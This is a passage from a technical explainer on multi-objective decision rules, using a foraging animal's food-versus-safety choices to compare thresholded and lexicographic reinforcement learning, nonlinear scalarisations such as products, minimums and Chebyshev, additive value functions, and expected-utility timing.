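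The forager can avoid the cycle by measuring slack from the best available option instead of comparing patches in pairs. With all three patches available, the most food is 2.0. The forager keeps every patch with at least 1.0, which leaves X and Y, and picks Y because it is safer. This procedure always produces a choice, but the choice depends on which patches are available. If X disappears, the most food is 1.4, so Z falls within the slack and the forager leaves Y for Z, which is safer still. Losing a patch it had already rejected changes its choice, much as an unusable patch did when the forager normalised its weights.

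Planning algorithms use this second version. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) describes a planner that first solves for the top objective alone and keeps, in each state, every action whose value is within a small tolerance of the best. It then solves for the second objective using only those actions, and so on down the list. The top objective in that paper is the largest single cost along the route, not the total, so the state must include the largest cost so far.

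The margin, or slack, is hard to set in an older planner of this kind, which Wray and colleagues published in 2015. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that the planner provably reaches the intended policy if the slack is small enough, but that slack this small generally leaves the user no room to express a preference. Wray and Zilberstein, who helped develop the planner, wrote in a paper with Pineda that exceeding this limit on the slack gives up the proof but can still be useful in practice.

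### Targets instead of margins

A threshold rule sets a target for each objective except the last. The agent caps every result at its target, so that anything beyond the target counts for nothing, and compares the capped results in order of priority. If they all tie, it maximises the last objective, which has no cap. With targets $t_1, \dots, t_{n-1}$, it compares the lists

$$\big(\min(x_1, t_1),\; \dots,\; \min(x_{n-1}, t_{n-1}),\; x_n\big)$$

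lexicographically. The usual name for this is thresholded lexicographic ordering.

Put safety first with a target of 3. The capped safety values of A, B and C are 0, 3 and 3. B and C tie, B has 4 portions of food against none, and the forager goes to B. A simple target has done what no set of weights could do. Other targets lead elsewhere:

| Safety target | Capped safety of A, B, C | Forager goes to |
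|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | A |
| 3 | 0, 3, 3 | B |
| 4 | 0, 4, 4 | B |
| 5 | 0, 4, 5 | C |
| 20 | 0, 4, 10 | C |

The threshold rule selects every patch on the front for some target, including the one in the dent. In the last row, the target is a safety of 20, which no patch reaches. A forager with a hard requirement of 20 would have no acceptable option, but one using the threshold rule chooses the patch that comes closest.

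Thresholds and slack both loosen strict priority. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the difference with a traveller, who might want to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest route allows (slack) or within 30 minutes (a threshold). Under a threshold rule, an option's capped score depends only on the option and the target, not on what else is available, so the rule never produces cyclic preferences, and removing a rejected option never changes the choice.

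Capping also partly fixes the swamping. Two patches that both exceed the safety target tie exactly, however noisy the measurements, so the forager chooses between them by food. Below the target, a tiny difference in safety still overrides any amount of food. If B offered a safety of 2.99 instead of 4, a forager with a target of 3 would leave it for C and give up all its food for a hundredth of a point. Above the target, a tiny difference in food can override a large difference in safety. Compare B with a patch that has 3.99 portions of food and a safety of 10. Both meet the target, so the forager chooses B and gives up six points of safety for a hundredth of a portion.

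The forager will give up any amount of food for more safety when it is below the safety target, but none once it is above it. This makes sense when the target marks a real boundary, such as the height of a flood wall or the charge a robot needs to get home. When a designer picks 3 because it is a round number, small measurement errors near 3 can determine what the forager does all day. When safety varies by chance, the average may meet the target even though some days fall far short of it.

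### From capped values to thresholded Q-learning

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári brought thresholds into reinforcement learning in 1998. Their method extends Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. That value estimates the return the agent will collect if it takes the action and acts as well as possible afterwards. In the multi-objective version the agent stores one such value per objective and caps it at the target:

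$$\hat{Q}_i(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left(t_i,\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}_i(s',a')\Big]\right).$$

The inner maximum covers only actions acceptable for every higher-priority objective. The agent chooses an action by comparing the actions' capped values in order of priority, as the forager compares patches.

Vamplew and others later gave the method a different implementation, known as thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) describes the work that followed. Vamplew's group showed that running the algorithm repeatedly with different targets finds many points on the front, including points in dents. Nguyen and others combined it with deep neural networks, and Li and Czarnecki adapted it to driving through intersections, using slack instead of fixed targets. Dornheim's own method trains one network for many targets at once, so the agent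 needn't start from scratch for each. He reports promising results on an image version of Deep Sea Treasure and on a metal-forming process.

Dornheim limits the method to problems where runs end after a finite number of steps and the objectives with targets give rewards only at the end. The second condition is needed because a Q-value counts only future rewards. Suppose a forager needs 3 portions a day, puts food first, and has eaten 2 by noon. For the afternoon it can choose a patch with 1 portion and a safety of 10, or one with 3 portions and a safety of 0. The food values, capped at 3, are 1 and 3, so it takes the dangerous patch, although one more portion would have met its target. With a weighted sum, the agent could ignore past rewards without harm.

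Adding the running total to the state fixes this. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a driver whose company refunds road tolls up to a budget, and who wants the most enjoyable trip within it. If the state includes the money left, a single reward is enough. It equals the pleasure of the destination if the driver stays within budget, and a penalty proportional to the overspending otherwise. Two trips that overspend by the same amount therefore get the same reward, however much they differ in pleasure. Adding the total also makes the set of states much larger. If there are several targets, the designer also has to find out which of them the agent can meet together.

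Tercan and Prabhu also found a failure that occurs even when rewards arrive only at the end. In a small maze, the agent's first objective is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles. The direct route takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while a clean detour takes four. If the goal gives a reward of 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the first step of the direct route has a value of 9 and the first step of the detour has a value of 7.29. With a target of 10, neither step reaches the target, so the agent takes the step with the higher value and crosses the bad tile. With a target of 7.29, the detour is acceptable. But in the square beside the goal, stepping into the goal is worth 10 and bumping into the wall is worth 9. Both exceed the target and neither touches a bad tile, so nothing in the rule makes the agent enter the goal.

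Slack measured from the best action does no better. The slack has to be at least 9 − 7.29 = 1.71 to allow the detour at the start, but less than 10 − 9 = 1 to rule out bumping into the wall beside the goal. Tercan and Prabhu show that one slack can satisfy both requirements only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, but designers normally set it close to 1.

In a longer maze, where each detour takes two extra steps, a sensible agent might go around tiles with a penalty of 5 and walk over tiles with a penalty of 4. According to Tercan and Prabhu, no uniform target or slack produces that policy. A weighted sum can produce it with a penalty of 2.25 per step, because a detour then adds 4.5, which is less than 5 but more than 4. Thresholds and weighted sums can each reach some compromises that the other cannot.

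Attempts to fix the learning rule haven't worked well. In one, Tercan and Prabhu updated each value using the action the agent would take next, instead of the best action for that objective. This stopped the agent from dithering beside the goal. But whenever a value rose past the threshold, the agent's choice changed and pushed the value back down, so the value kept oscillating. A buffer could steady the policy, but the quality of the result then depended on the starting values.

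### Learning a strict order

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the targets and returned to strict priority, with a small tolerance $\tau$ to allow for noise. Their first family of algorithms stores a Q-value for each objective. The agent keeps the actions whose value on the first objective is within $\tau$ of the best, filters those on the second objective in the same way, and so on, then picks at random from whatever remains. It occasionally takes a random action instead, to keep exploring. They point out that Gábor's algorithm is the special case $\tau = 0$, where noisy estimates can break every tie.

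Skalse and colleagues prove that the filtering agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. Four are standard: finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, discounting or certain termination, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace while the agent keeps trying everything. The fifth is that $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. (This must mean actions with different values, since a tie would make the smallest difference zero.) They admit that this condition is strong, because in general nobody can work out the limit beforehand. A designer would need to know the same gap to imitate strict priority with large weights.

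If the tolerance $\tau$ is too large, the agent still loses at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ in return on the top objective, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, because it can give up at most $\tau$ at each step. With a tolerance of 0.1, this limit is 1 unit at a discount factor of 0.9 and 10 units at 0.99, so a tolerance that looks negligible in a single decision may not be negligible over a run. The same limit holds for the second objective, but there is none for the third and below, since a loose filter may admit an action that is slightly better on the second objective and disastrous on the third.

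The second family adjusts the policy directly. Suppose the policy already achieves a level $k_1$ on the first objective. The algorithm then solves

$$\text{maximise } K_2(\theta) \quad \text{subject to } K_1(\theta) \ge k_1 - \tau,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and $K_1$ and $K_2$ measure its performance on the two objectives. To enforce the condition, the algorithm attaches a multiplier to the first objective, raises it whenever performance falls below the required level, and lowers it when there is room to spare. All objectives train together, but the lower ones learn more slowly, so that the higher ones settle first.

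Each update therefore follows a weighted sum of the objectives, but the algorithm adjusts the weights as it learns, so the designer no longer has to guess a ratio of 1,000. Skalse and colleagues prove that this method keeps the guarantee of the single-reward algorithm it builds on. If that algorithm finds a local optimum for one reward, the lexicographic version finds a local lexicographic optimum, up to an error that depends on what the network can represent. Both families guarantee safety only in the final policy, not during learning.

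They tested both families, with safety ranked above performance, against three methods that maximise reward under a fixed limit on cost, with ten runs each. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the filtering agent earned the most reward of the safe agents. The two policy-adjusting agents reduced cost further but earned less reward.

The filtering agent was the safest in a large grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent on one step in ten, but it never earned any reward. This looks like swamping in practice, because a strict safety-first agent has reason not to head for the goal if every route carries some risk of a push onto an unsafe square. The two policy-adjusting agents were about as safe as most of the other agents and earned the most reward, so the details of the learning method can matter as much as the rule itself.

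In the last test, a car had to cross a busy intersection. Every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random, but all of them learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, since an agent that can't improve its first objective at least improves its second. That may be right for a delivery schedule, but a car that can't learn to avoid collisions should probably stay parked. A ranking of objectives can't express that unless someone adds a minimum standard.

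### Projecting the lower objective's update

Tercan and Prabhu's Lexicographic Projection Algorithm keeps the targets but uses gradients instead of Q-values. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises that objective fastest. The algorithm finds the most important objective that is still below its target, removes any part of its gradient that would harm higher-priority objectives, and follows what remains.

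Suppose a policy has two parameters, the gradient for safety is (1, 0), and the gradient for food is (−1, 1). Following the food gradient would lower safety, because its first entry is negative. Removing that entry leaves (0, 1), which still raises food and, for a very small step, doesn't change safety. But real steps are larger, and when an objective curves downward, even a step perpendicular to its gradient lowers it slightly. Tercan and Prabhu therefore tilt the direction slightly towards the safety gradient, by an angle the designer chooses. The algorithm stops when no direction improves the current objective without lowering a higher-priority one.

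Their guarantee holds when the objectives are smooth and concave in the parameters and the steps are small enough. Each step then raises the current objective without lowering any more important one, until the algorithm reaches the best point or has no acceptable direction left. The return of a neural-network policy is not generally concave in its parameters, so the guarantee does not cover the learning agents in their experiments.

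The new method's results there were mixed. In a maze where the first objective was to avoid penalized tiles along the way, 7 of 10 training runs produced policies that succeeded in 90% of episodes. When the first objective was to reach the goal, the case where thresholded Q-learning fails, 4 of 10 did. In a third task, the agent had to find one fruit with the right mix of six nutrients among the 32 at the tips of a branching tree. Thresholded Q-learning and projection without the tilt both failed. Projection with a well-chosen tilt succeeded, but the outcome was sensitive to the angle.

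Qiu and colleagues object that both this method and the policy-adjusting one of Skalse and colleagues require tolerances or targets that match the scale of the rewards. Both methods therefore depend on units, which strict priority was supposed to make irrelevant. Qiu and colleagues' own method uses no tolerance by default. Each update moves in the direction closest to the lowest-priority objective's gradient, chosen from those that reduce no higher-priority objective, at least for very small steps. When objectives conflict badly, the only update that meets this condition may be no change at all. To keep learning, the method works on only the top k objectives, with k chosen at random, and drops the lowest of them whenever it gets stuck.

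The paper proves convergence to a local or global lexicographic optimum for smooth objectives and small enough steps, and reports better and more stable performance than both earlier methods. Its experiments all use variants of one two-dimensional navigation task. Its projection also has no tilt by default, and untilted projection failed on the fruit tree. The random choice of objectives may make up for this, but nobody seems to have tested the method on the fruit tree.

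The latest work, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), applies strict priority to language models. It trains a student model using several specialist models, each responsible for one or more rewards in a fixed order of importance. The method scores the student's answer on the rewards and finds the most important one on which it falls short. The specialist for that reward then corrects the answer word by word. If a correction works against a more important specialist, the method modifies the correction by projection. Deciding whether an answer falls short presumably requires a threshold. If that threshold were so high that nearly every answer fell short on the first reward, the first specialist would do nearly all the teaching.

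## Nonlinear formulas: diminishing returns, products and minimums

Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, describe a shopper who prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. No weighted sum fits both choices, because the first choice implies that a pair of trousers is worth more than a jacket, and six pairs would then score higher than three of each. The shopper's preferences are still sensible, because a fourth pair of trousers is worth less than a first jacket.

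To fit such choices, a formula must let the value of one more unit fall as the agent gets more of it. Economists often use a family of formulas with one adjustable exponent, $r$:

$$U = \left(w_1 x_1^{\,r} + w_2 x_2^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}.$$

The amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$ are zero or more, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. When $r = 1$, the exponents disappear and the formula is a weighted sum. When $r = 1/2$, the formula adds square roots, so quadrupling the food only doubles food's contribution inside the bracket.

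Nobody can put $r = 0$ into the formula, because $1/r$ would divide by zero, but the scores approach a limit. When $r$ is close to 0, $x^r$ is about $1 + r\ln x$. Since the weights add up to 1, the bracket is about $1 + r(w_1 \ln x_1 + w_2 \ln x_2)$, and raising that to the power $1/r$ gives

$$U \to e^{\,w_1 \ln x_1 + w_2 \ln x_2} = x_1^{w_1} x_2^{w_2}.$$

This is a product. With equal weights it is the square root of $x_1 x_2$, which ranks options in the same order as $x_1 x_2$.

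As $r$ falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the smaller of the two amounts. With amounts of 2 and 4 and equal weights, the score is 2.14 at $r = -10$ and 2.01 at $r = -100$. At $r = -10$, the 2 becomes 1/1,024 and the 4 becomes about one millionth, so the bracket depends almost entirely on the smaller amount. The weights have no effect in the limit, so to make one objective count for more, a designer has to rescale the amounts, as in $\min(a_1 x_1, a_2 x_2)$, the form in the Minneapolis Fed's notes on the same family.

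Here is how an option with 9 portions of food and 4 points of safety scores under equal weights:

| $r$ | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 6.5 |
| 1/2 | Average of the square roots, squared | 6.25 |
| 0 | Square root of the product | 6 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 5.54 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 4 |

The lower the exponent, the more the weaker objective lowers the combined score. Exponents above 1 favour lopsided options, so they are no use to a designer who wants balance.

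### The scarcer objective becomes dearer

To find the exchange rate, suppose an agent gains a little of objective 1 and gives up just enough of objective 2 to keep its score the same. As CORE Econ's *Leibniz 3.2.1* derives for any smooth formula, the rate is the extra score from a unit of objective 1 divided by the extra score from a unit of objective 2. In this family, the extra score from a unit of objective $i$ is

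$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i} = w_i\, x_i^{\,r-1}\, U^{1-r}.$$

The last factor is the same for both objectives and cancels, which leaves

$$\text{exchange rate} = \frac{w_1}{w_2}\left(\frac{x_2}{x_1}\right)^{1-r}.$$

Let objective 1 be food and objective 2 safety, so that the rate is the safety a forager will give up for one more portion. In a weighted sum the exponent $1-r$ is zero and the rate never moves. For any lower $r$, the rate rises as food becomes scarce relative to safety. With equal weights:

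| Forager has | $r = 1$ | $r = 1/2$ | $r \to 0$ | $r = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 food, 8 safety | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 food, 5 safety | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 food, 2 safety | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Wendner's *Perfect complements (Leontief utility)* shows that when the score is the minimum of two goods, extra units of the more plentiful one add nothing. In very small swaps, a forager short of food would give up surplus safety for any amount of food, but wouldn't trade away food for any amount of safety.

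Economists summarise the exponent as the elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-r)$. When the rate at which an agent can swap two goods changes by 1%, an elasticity of 1 means that the agent changes the ratio in which it takes them by about 1%. The elasticity is infinite for the weighted sum, 1 for the product and 0 for the minimum. *The Use of Cobb-Douglas and Constant Elasticity of Substitution Utility Functions* describes a spreadsheet in which students set the elasticity directly. The default is 1.01, presumably because the formula would divide by zero at exactly 1.

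Measurements could refute this family of formulas. On logarithmic scales, the exchange rate plotted against the ratio of the two amounts should be a straight line with slope $1-r$. Two rates measured at different ratios determine $r$ and the weights, and a third can show that the formula is wrong. The rate also depends only on the ratio, so a forager with 1 portion and 1 point of safety should exchange portions for safety at the same rate as one with 100 of each. That seems doubtful for an animal close to starving.

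### The three patches under each formula

With equal weights, which the table leaves out because they don't affect the order, the patches score as follows:

| Formula | A (10, 0) | B (4, 4) | C (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Sum of square roots | 3.16 | 4 | 3.16 |
| Product | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The forager chooses B under all three nonlinear formulas, which it could not do under any weighted sum. With square roots, it chooses B only when the weight on food is between about 0.37 and 0.63. It chooses C below that range and A above it. Under a weighted sum, raising the weight on food makes the forager switch directly from C, which has no food, to A, which has no safety.

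At equal weights, B wins for any exponent below about 0.76. If the dent in the front were deeper, B would need a lower exponent to win. For example, if B offered only 2 food and 2 safety, its square roots would add up to 2.83 and it would lose to A and C, but it would still win under the product.

With a product or a minimum, an option that scores zero on one drive scores zero overall. Patches A and C therefore score zero, and patch B wins at every pair of positive weights. A patch with a tenth of a portion of food and a tenth of a point of safety would also beat A. This is right if a zero means death. If it means one poor day, a forager who chose that patch over A would give up nearly ten portions of food for a tenth of a point of safety, and square roots are a better choice.

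### Shortfalls from a reference point

The minimum picks the option whose worst objective is furthest above zero. The Chebyshev rule instead picks the option whose worst objective falls least short of a reference point, usually an ideal that no option reaches. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2024), in *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write it, for a reference point $z$, as

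$$S(x) = -\Big(\max_i\, w_i\,|z_i - x_i| \;+\; \varepsilon \sum_i w_i\,|z_i - x_i|\Big).$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ breaks ties. We can set it to zero for now and use a reference point of 10 food and 10 safety, with weights of one half. Patch A falls short by 0 on food and 10 on safety, so its worst weighted shortfall is 5. The worst weighted shortfall is also 5 for C but only 3 for B, so the forager goes to B. It chooses B for any food weight between 0.375 and 0.625, A above that range and C below it.

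On the chart of food against safety, the points with equal Chebyshev scores form a right-angled corner, which can reach into a dent in the front where a weighted sum's straight line cannot. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that varying this rule's weights can produce every policy on the front, whether or not the agents may act at random. Even when random choice lets weighted sums reach the whole front too, their weights give the designer less control over which policy results.

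The rule also selects some policies that are only *weakly* optimal, meaning that no other policy is better on every objective. Patch B and a patch with 4 food and 9 safety have the same worst shortfall, so they tie when $\varepsilon = 0$, even though the second patch is better. A small positive $\varepsilon$ breaks the tie in favor of the second patch.

A policy that a Chebyshev formula can reach in theory may still be hard to learn, as the agents in Shah and Jeewa's submarine experiment showed. One likely reason is that only the worst objective affects the score, so the direction of learning can change abruptly when a different objective becomes the worst. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, blame fixed rules of this kind for erratic gradients and unstable training in deep networks.

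A common remedy replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation:

$$\mu \ln \sum_i e^{\,w_i (z_i - x_i)/\mu}.$$

A small $\mu$ gives nearly the maximum, and a large one ranks options much as a weighted sum does. At $\mu = 1$, the smoothed shortfall is 3.7 for B and 5.0 for A, so the forager still chooses B. At $\mu = 10$, it is 9.9 for B and 9.7 for A, so the forager chooses an extreme option again. Murillo-González and colleagues therefore adjust the smoothing during training. Their method sharpens the rule when the objectives are aligned and softens it when they conflict. They report that it finds policies in dents where weighted sums fail and fixed nonlinear rules are unstable.

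*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation problems, found that smooth Chebyshev was the most robust of the scalarisations it compared, as measured by hypervolume, when Pareto fronts had deep dents. But smooth Chebyshev needs an ideal point, which a learning agent doesn't know in advance. The benchmark's agents used an estimate that changed during training, so the same outcome could score differently at different stages.

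Taking the ideal point from the best available values causes the same problem as normalising by them. Suppose the occupied patch D, which has 20 portions, raises the reference point to 20 food. The worst weighted shortfall is then 5 for A, 8 for B and 10 for C, so the forager switches from B to A.

### When separate curves are enough

Most of these formulas are less exotic than they look. For $r$ between 0 and 1, the outer power $1/r$ doesn't change the order of the scores, so the agent might as well add up $w_1 x_1^r$ and $w_2 x_2^r$. For positive amounts, taking logarithms turns a product into a sum as well. In each case the agent draws one curve per objective and adds the heights,

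$$v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + \dots + v_n(x_n),$$

which is a great convenience when there are many objectives. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, mention a model for the US Air Force that added up 134 such curves to compare 43 proposed systems.

*Mutual preferential independence* permits this. It holds if, whenever two options have the same levels on any group of objectives, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what those levels are. Continuous preferences over three or more objectives that matter can be represented by a sum of separate curves exactly when this condition holds. Smith and Dyer credit the result to Debreu's 1960 paper, which circulated earlier as Debreu (1959), *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, and to Keeney and Raiffa's textbook, whose manuscript is Raiffa and Keeney (1975), *Decision Analysis with Multiple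 Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*.

Drives can easily violate it. Suppose a forager cannot eat while thirsty, like the simulated agents of Singh and colleagues. One patch has 10 food and 2 safety, and another has 2 food and 6 safety. If both have plenty of water, the forager chooses the patch with more food. If neither has water and the forager is thirsty, it can't use the food, so it chooses the safer patch. No sum of separate curves can reproduce this switch, because water adds the same amount to both patches' scores and so can't change which is higher.

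Bouyssou and Pirlot describe diners who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish. They report that many authors attribute such failures to badly chosen objectives. The forager's designer could replace "food" with "food the forager can eat with the water it has". The sum then works again, but the objective no longer represents hunger alone.

With only two objectives, preferential independence is too weak to guarantee that separate curves can describe someone's preferences, since it may mean only that extra food is welcome at every level of safety. Steps that are worth the same at one level of the other objective must also be worth the same at every other level. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine a consultant choosing an office, who would let his commute grow from 20 minutes to at most 25 to have 78% of his clients nearby instead of 70%. He would accept the same increase to go from 78% to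 88%, so the two steps are worth the same to him. If separate curves describe his preferences, the two steps must also be worth the same as each other when his commute starts at 40 minutes, although the increase he would accept for each may no longer be five minutes.

Even when separate curves exist, an observer can't find them by studying one objective at a time. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a term for consumption. Asked for the quality halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person would naturally answer 0.6. But the correct halfway point for an additive formula is about 0.45. With consumption fixed, 50 years at quality 0.2 are as good as 10 years at 0.45, and 50 years at 0.45 are as good as 10 years at perfect health, so each step up in quality makes up for the same drop from 50 years to 10. An analyst who drew the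 curve through 0.6 and added it to the others would rank some lives wrongly. An experimenter who measured a rat's appetite for food and for water separately, then added the results, could make the same mistake.

### Products and logarithms under chance

A product and a sum of logarithms rank all sure outcomes alike, provided the amounts are positive. Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that they stop being equivalent once the agent scores each possible outcome and averages the scores. (An agent could also average the outcomes before scoring them, which is a different rule.)

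Suppose a forager can have 4 food and 4 safety for certain, or toss a coin to get either 1 of each or 9 of each. Under the product, the sure option scores 16 and the coin toss averages (1 + 81)/2 = 41, so the forager gambles. Under the sum of logarithms, the sure option scores $\ln 16 = 2.77$ and the coin toss averages $(\ln 1 + \ln 81)/2 = 2.20$, so the forager takes the sure option. Both rules rank certain outcomes in the same order, so an observer can't tell which rule a forager uses from choices between certain outcomes alone.

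Another pair of gambles shows whether any sum of separate curves can represent the forager's preferences. In one, the forager has an even chance of 10 food and 10 safety or of nothing. In the other, it has an even chance of patch A or patch C. Each objective has the same chance of being 10 or 0 in both gambles, so any sum of separate curves gives them equal averages. The product averages 50 for the first gamble and 0 for the second. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, defined independence as indifference between the two gambles in every such pair, and showed that an additive utility exists when this condition holds.

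Many agents would not be. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, introduced a condition called *utility independence* that allows for them. It requires that the agent's choices among gambles on some objectives, with the rest held fixed, stay the same wherever the rest are fixed. This is stronger than preferential independence, since a certainty is a gamble with only one outcome. If it holds for every group of objectives, the utility takes the form

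$$1 + kU = (1 + k\,k_1 u_1)(1 + k\,k_2 u_2)\cdots(1 + k\,k_n u_n),$$

or is a plain weighted sum of the $u_i$, which is the limit as $k$ goes to 0. Each $u_i$ is a curve for one objective, running from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. With two objectives the formula multiplies out to

$$U = k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + (1 - k_1 - k_2)\,u_1 u_2.$$

Setting $k_1 = 0.2$ means that having the best food and the worst safety is exactly as good as a 20% chance of the best on both and an 80% chance of the worst on both. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are food and safety divided by 10, and both constants are 0.2, patch A scores 0.2 and patch B scores 0.256, so B wins. If both constants are 0.5, the last term is zero and the formula becomes a weighted sum. A then scores 0.5 and B scores 0.4, so A wins.

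The thirsty forager fails this test too. Suppose it maximises its average meal and can choose between 4 portions for certain and a coin toss between none and 10. If it has enough water to eat 10 portions, it takes the coin toss, which averages 5. If it has enough water for only 3, it takes the certain meal, because it can eat 3 of those portions but would average only 1.5 from the toss.

### Zero points, scales and negative values

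When patches are ranked by a weighted sum, the order depends on the scale of each objective but not on where its zero lies, because adding 5 to every safety score raises every patch's total equally. A ranking by product depends on the zero instead. Recording food in grams multiplies every product by 200 and leaves the order unchanged, but moving the zero can reverse it. If safety ran from 5 to 15 instead of from 0 to 10, A would score 10 × 5 = 50 and B would score 4 × 9 = 36, so the forager would leave B although no patch had changed.

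Square roots and minimums depend on both the zero point and the scale. The same shift in the zero point also makes A beat B under either formula. To see the effect of scale, suppose one option has 5 portions of food and 3 points of safety, and another has 2 portions and 8 points. The first has the higher minimum, 3 against 2. If food is measured in grams instead, the second has the higher minimum, 8 against 3.

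Unlike food, a safety score usually has no natural zero. A designer can sometimes solve this by measuring safety as the chance of surviving the day. A product is then easy to interpret, because an animal benefits from what it has gained only if it survives, so a zero chance of survival should cancel everything else.

Negative numbers cause worse problems, and they are common in the rewards of artificial agents because designers use penalties for damage and for wasted time or energy. A product ranks −3 and −4, which multiply to 12, above 2 and 2, which multiply to 4. If safety is −1, ten portions of food give −10 and four give −4, so more food makes the score worse. Square roots and logarithms of negative numbers have no real-number value. The designer can add a constant to make every amount positive, but the choice of constant can determine which option scores highest.

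The minimum also gives no credit for improving any drive except the worst, and this problem grows with the number of drives. Suppose a drought leaves one unit of water in every patch, and every patch has more than one unit each of food and safety. All patches then score 1, so the forager has no reason to look for food or avoid predators. Under a product, the one unit of water multiplies every score equally, so the other drives still decide where the forager goes. If the water runs out, every product is zero and the forager is as indifferent as it was under the minimum.

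## Applying a nonlinear rule over time and under chance

Suppose the forager tosses a coin each morning to choose between patch A (10 food, 0 safety) and patch C (0 food, 10 safety), and judges the outcome by the smaller of its food and its safety. Over many mornings it averages 5 food and 5 safety. The smaller of those averages is 5, so the coin toss beats patch B, which gives 4 of each. But each morning the forager gets either no food or no safety, so its daily score is always 0. The average of those daily scores is also 0, which is worse than B's 4.

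Both calculations use the minimum, and they differ only in when the averaging happens. The *utility of averages* averages each objective over the possible runs and then applies the aggregation rule. The *average of utilities* applies the rule to each run and then averages the scores. If $\mathbf{G}$ is the list of returns from one run and $u$ is the rule,

$$\text{utility of averages} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big), \qquad \text{average of utilities} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big].$$

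Researchers in reinforcement learning call these scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR).

| Rule | Patch B | Coin toss, utility of averages | Coin toss, average of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of square roots | 4 | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| Product | 16 | 25 | 0 |
| Minimum | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The two readings always agree for a weighted sum. They also agree for any rule if neither the environment nor the agent's choices involve chance, since every run is then the same. For a concave rule, the average of utilities is never higher than the utility of averages, by Jensen's inequality. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, warn that a method for maximising the utility of averages therefore guarantees nothing about the average of utilities. A policy can maximise the utility of averages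 and still have an average utility of zero.

Thresholds have the same ambiguity. If the safety target is 3, the coin toss meets it on average and yields 5 food against B's 4, so the coin toss wins. If the forager caps each day's safety at 3 before averaging, the coin toss averages only 1.5 safety against B's 3, so B wins.

### How long is a run?

The right reading depends on whether the results are pooled. Rodriguez-Soto recommends the utility of averages for a commuter who takes the same route every day, and the average of utilities for a patient who will have only one course of treatment.

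An animal's life contains many days, so its case can differ from the patient's even though it lives only once. Suppose the forager can store food, and a safe day makes up for a dangerous one, so that only its totals matter. It then applies the minimum to its total food and total safety over the whole run. If it tosses a coin on each of two days, it has an even chance of visiting each of the coin's two patches once and getting 10 each of food and safety. Otherwise its minimum is 0. The average minimum is 5, compared with 8 for two days at B. Tossing a coin still gives a lower average than B after fifteen days, 59.3 against 60, but a higher one after sixteen, 64.3 against 64. After a hundred days it averages about 460 against B's 400.

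The average of utilities approaches the utility of averages as a run gets longer, provided the results are additive and no single bad day is fatal.

### Plans that reverse

Even without chance, a nonlinear rule can make an agent abandon its own plan. Rodriguez-Soto gives a two-step example, retold here as a forager's journey. The forager picks up 1 portion of food at its first stop. At its second, it chooses between a sheltered patch with 2 food and 20 safety and a rich patch with 3 food and 1 safety. It uses the Chebyshev rule, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from a reference point, here 3.5 food and 20 safety. Each missing portion of food counts as 1, and each missing point of safety counts as 1/19.

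| Where the forager compares | Sheltered patch | Rich patch |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | total (3, 20), shortfall 0.5 | total (4, 1), shortfall 1 |
| At the second stop | still to come (2, 20), shortfall 1.5 | still to come (3, 1), shortfall 1 |

At the start, the forager plans to go to the sheltered patch. When it reaches the second stop and compares only what is still to come, it prefers the rich patch. It no longer counts the portion it picked up earlier, so the sheltered patch now seems 1.5 portions short instead of 0.5.

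The conflict remains even if the forager can choose at random. If it applies the rule to averages, the best plan at the start is to take the sheltered patch with probability three quarters, but at the second stop the best probability is one quarter.

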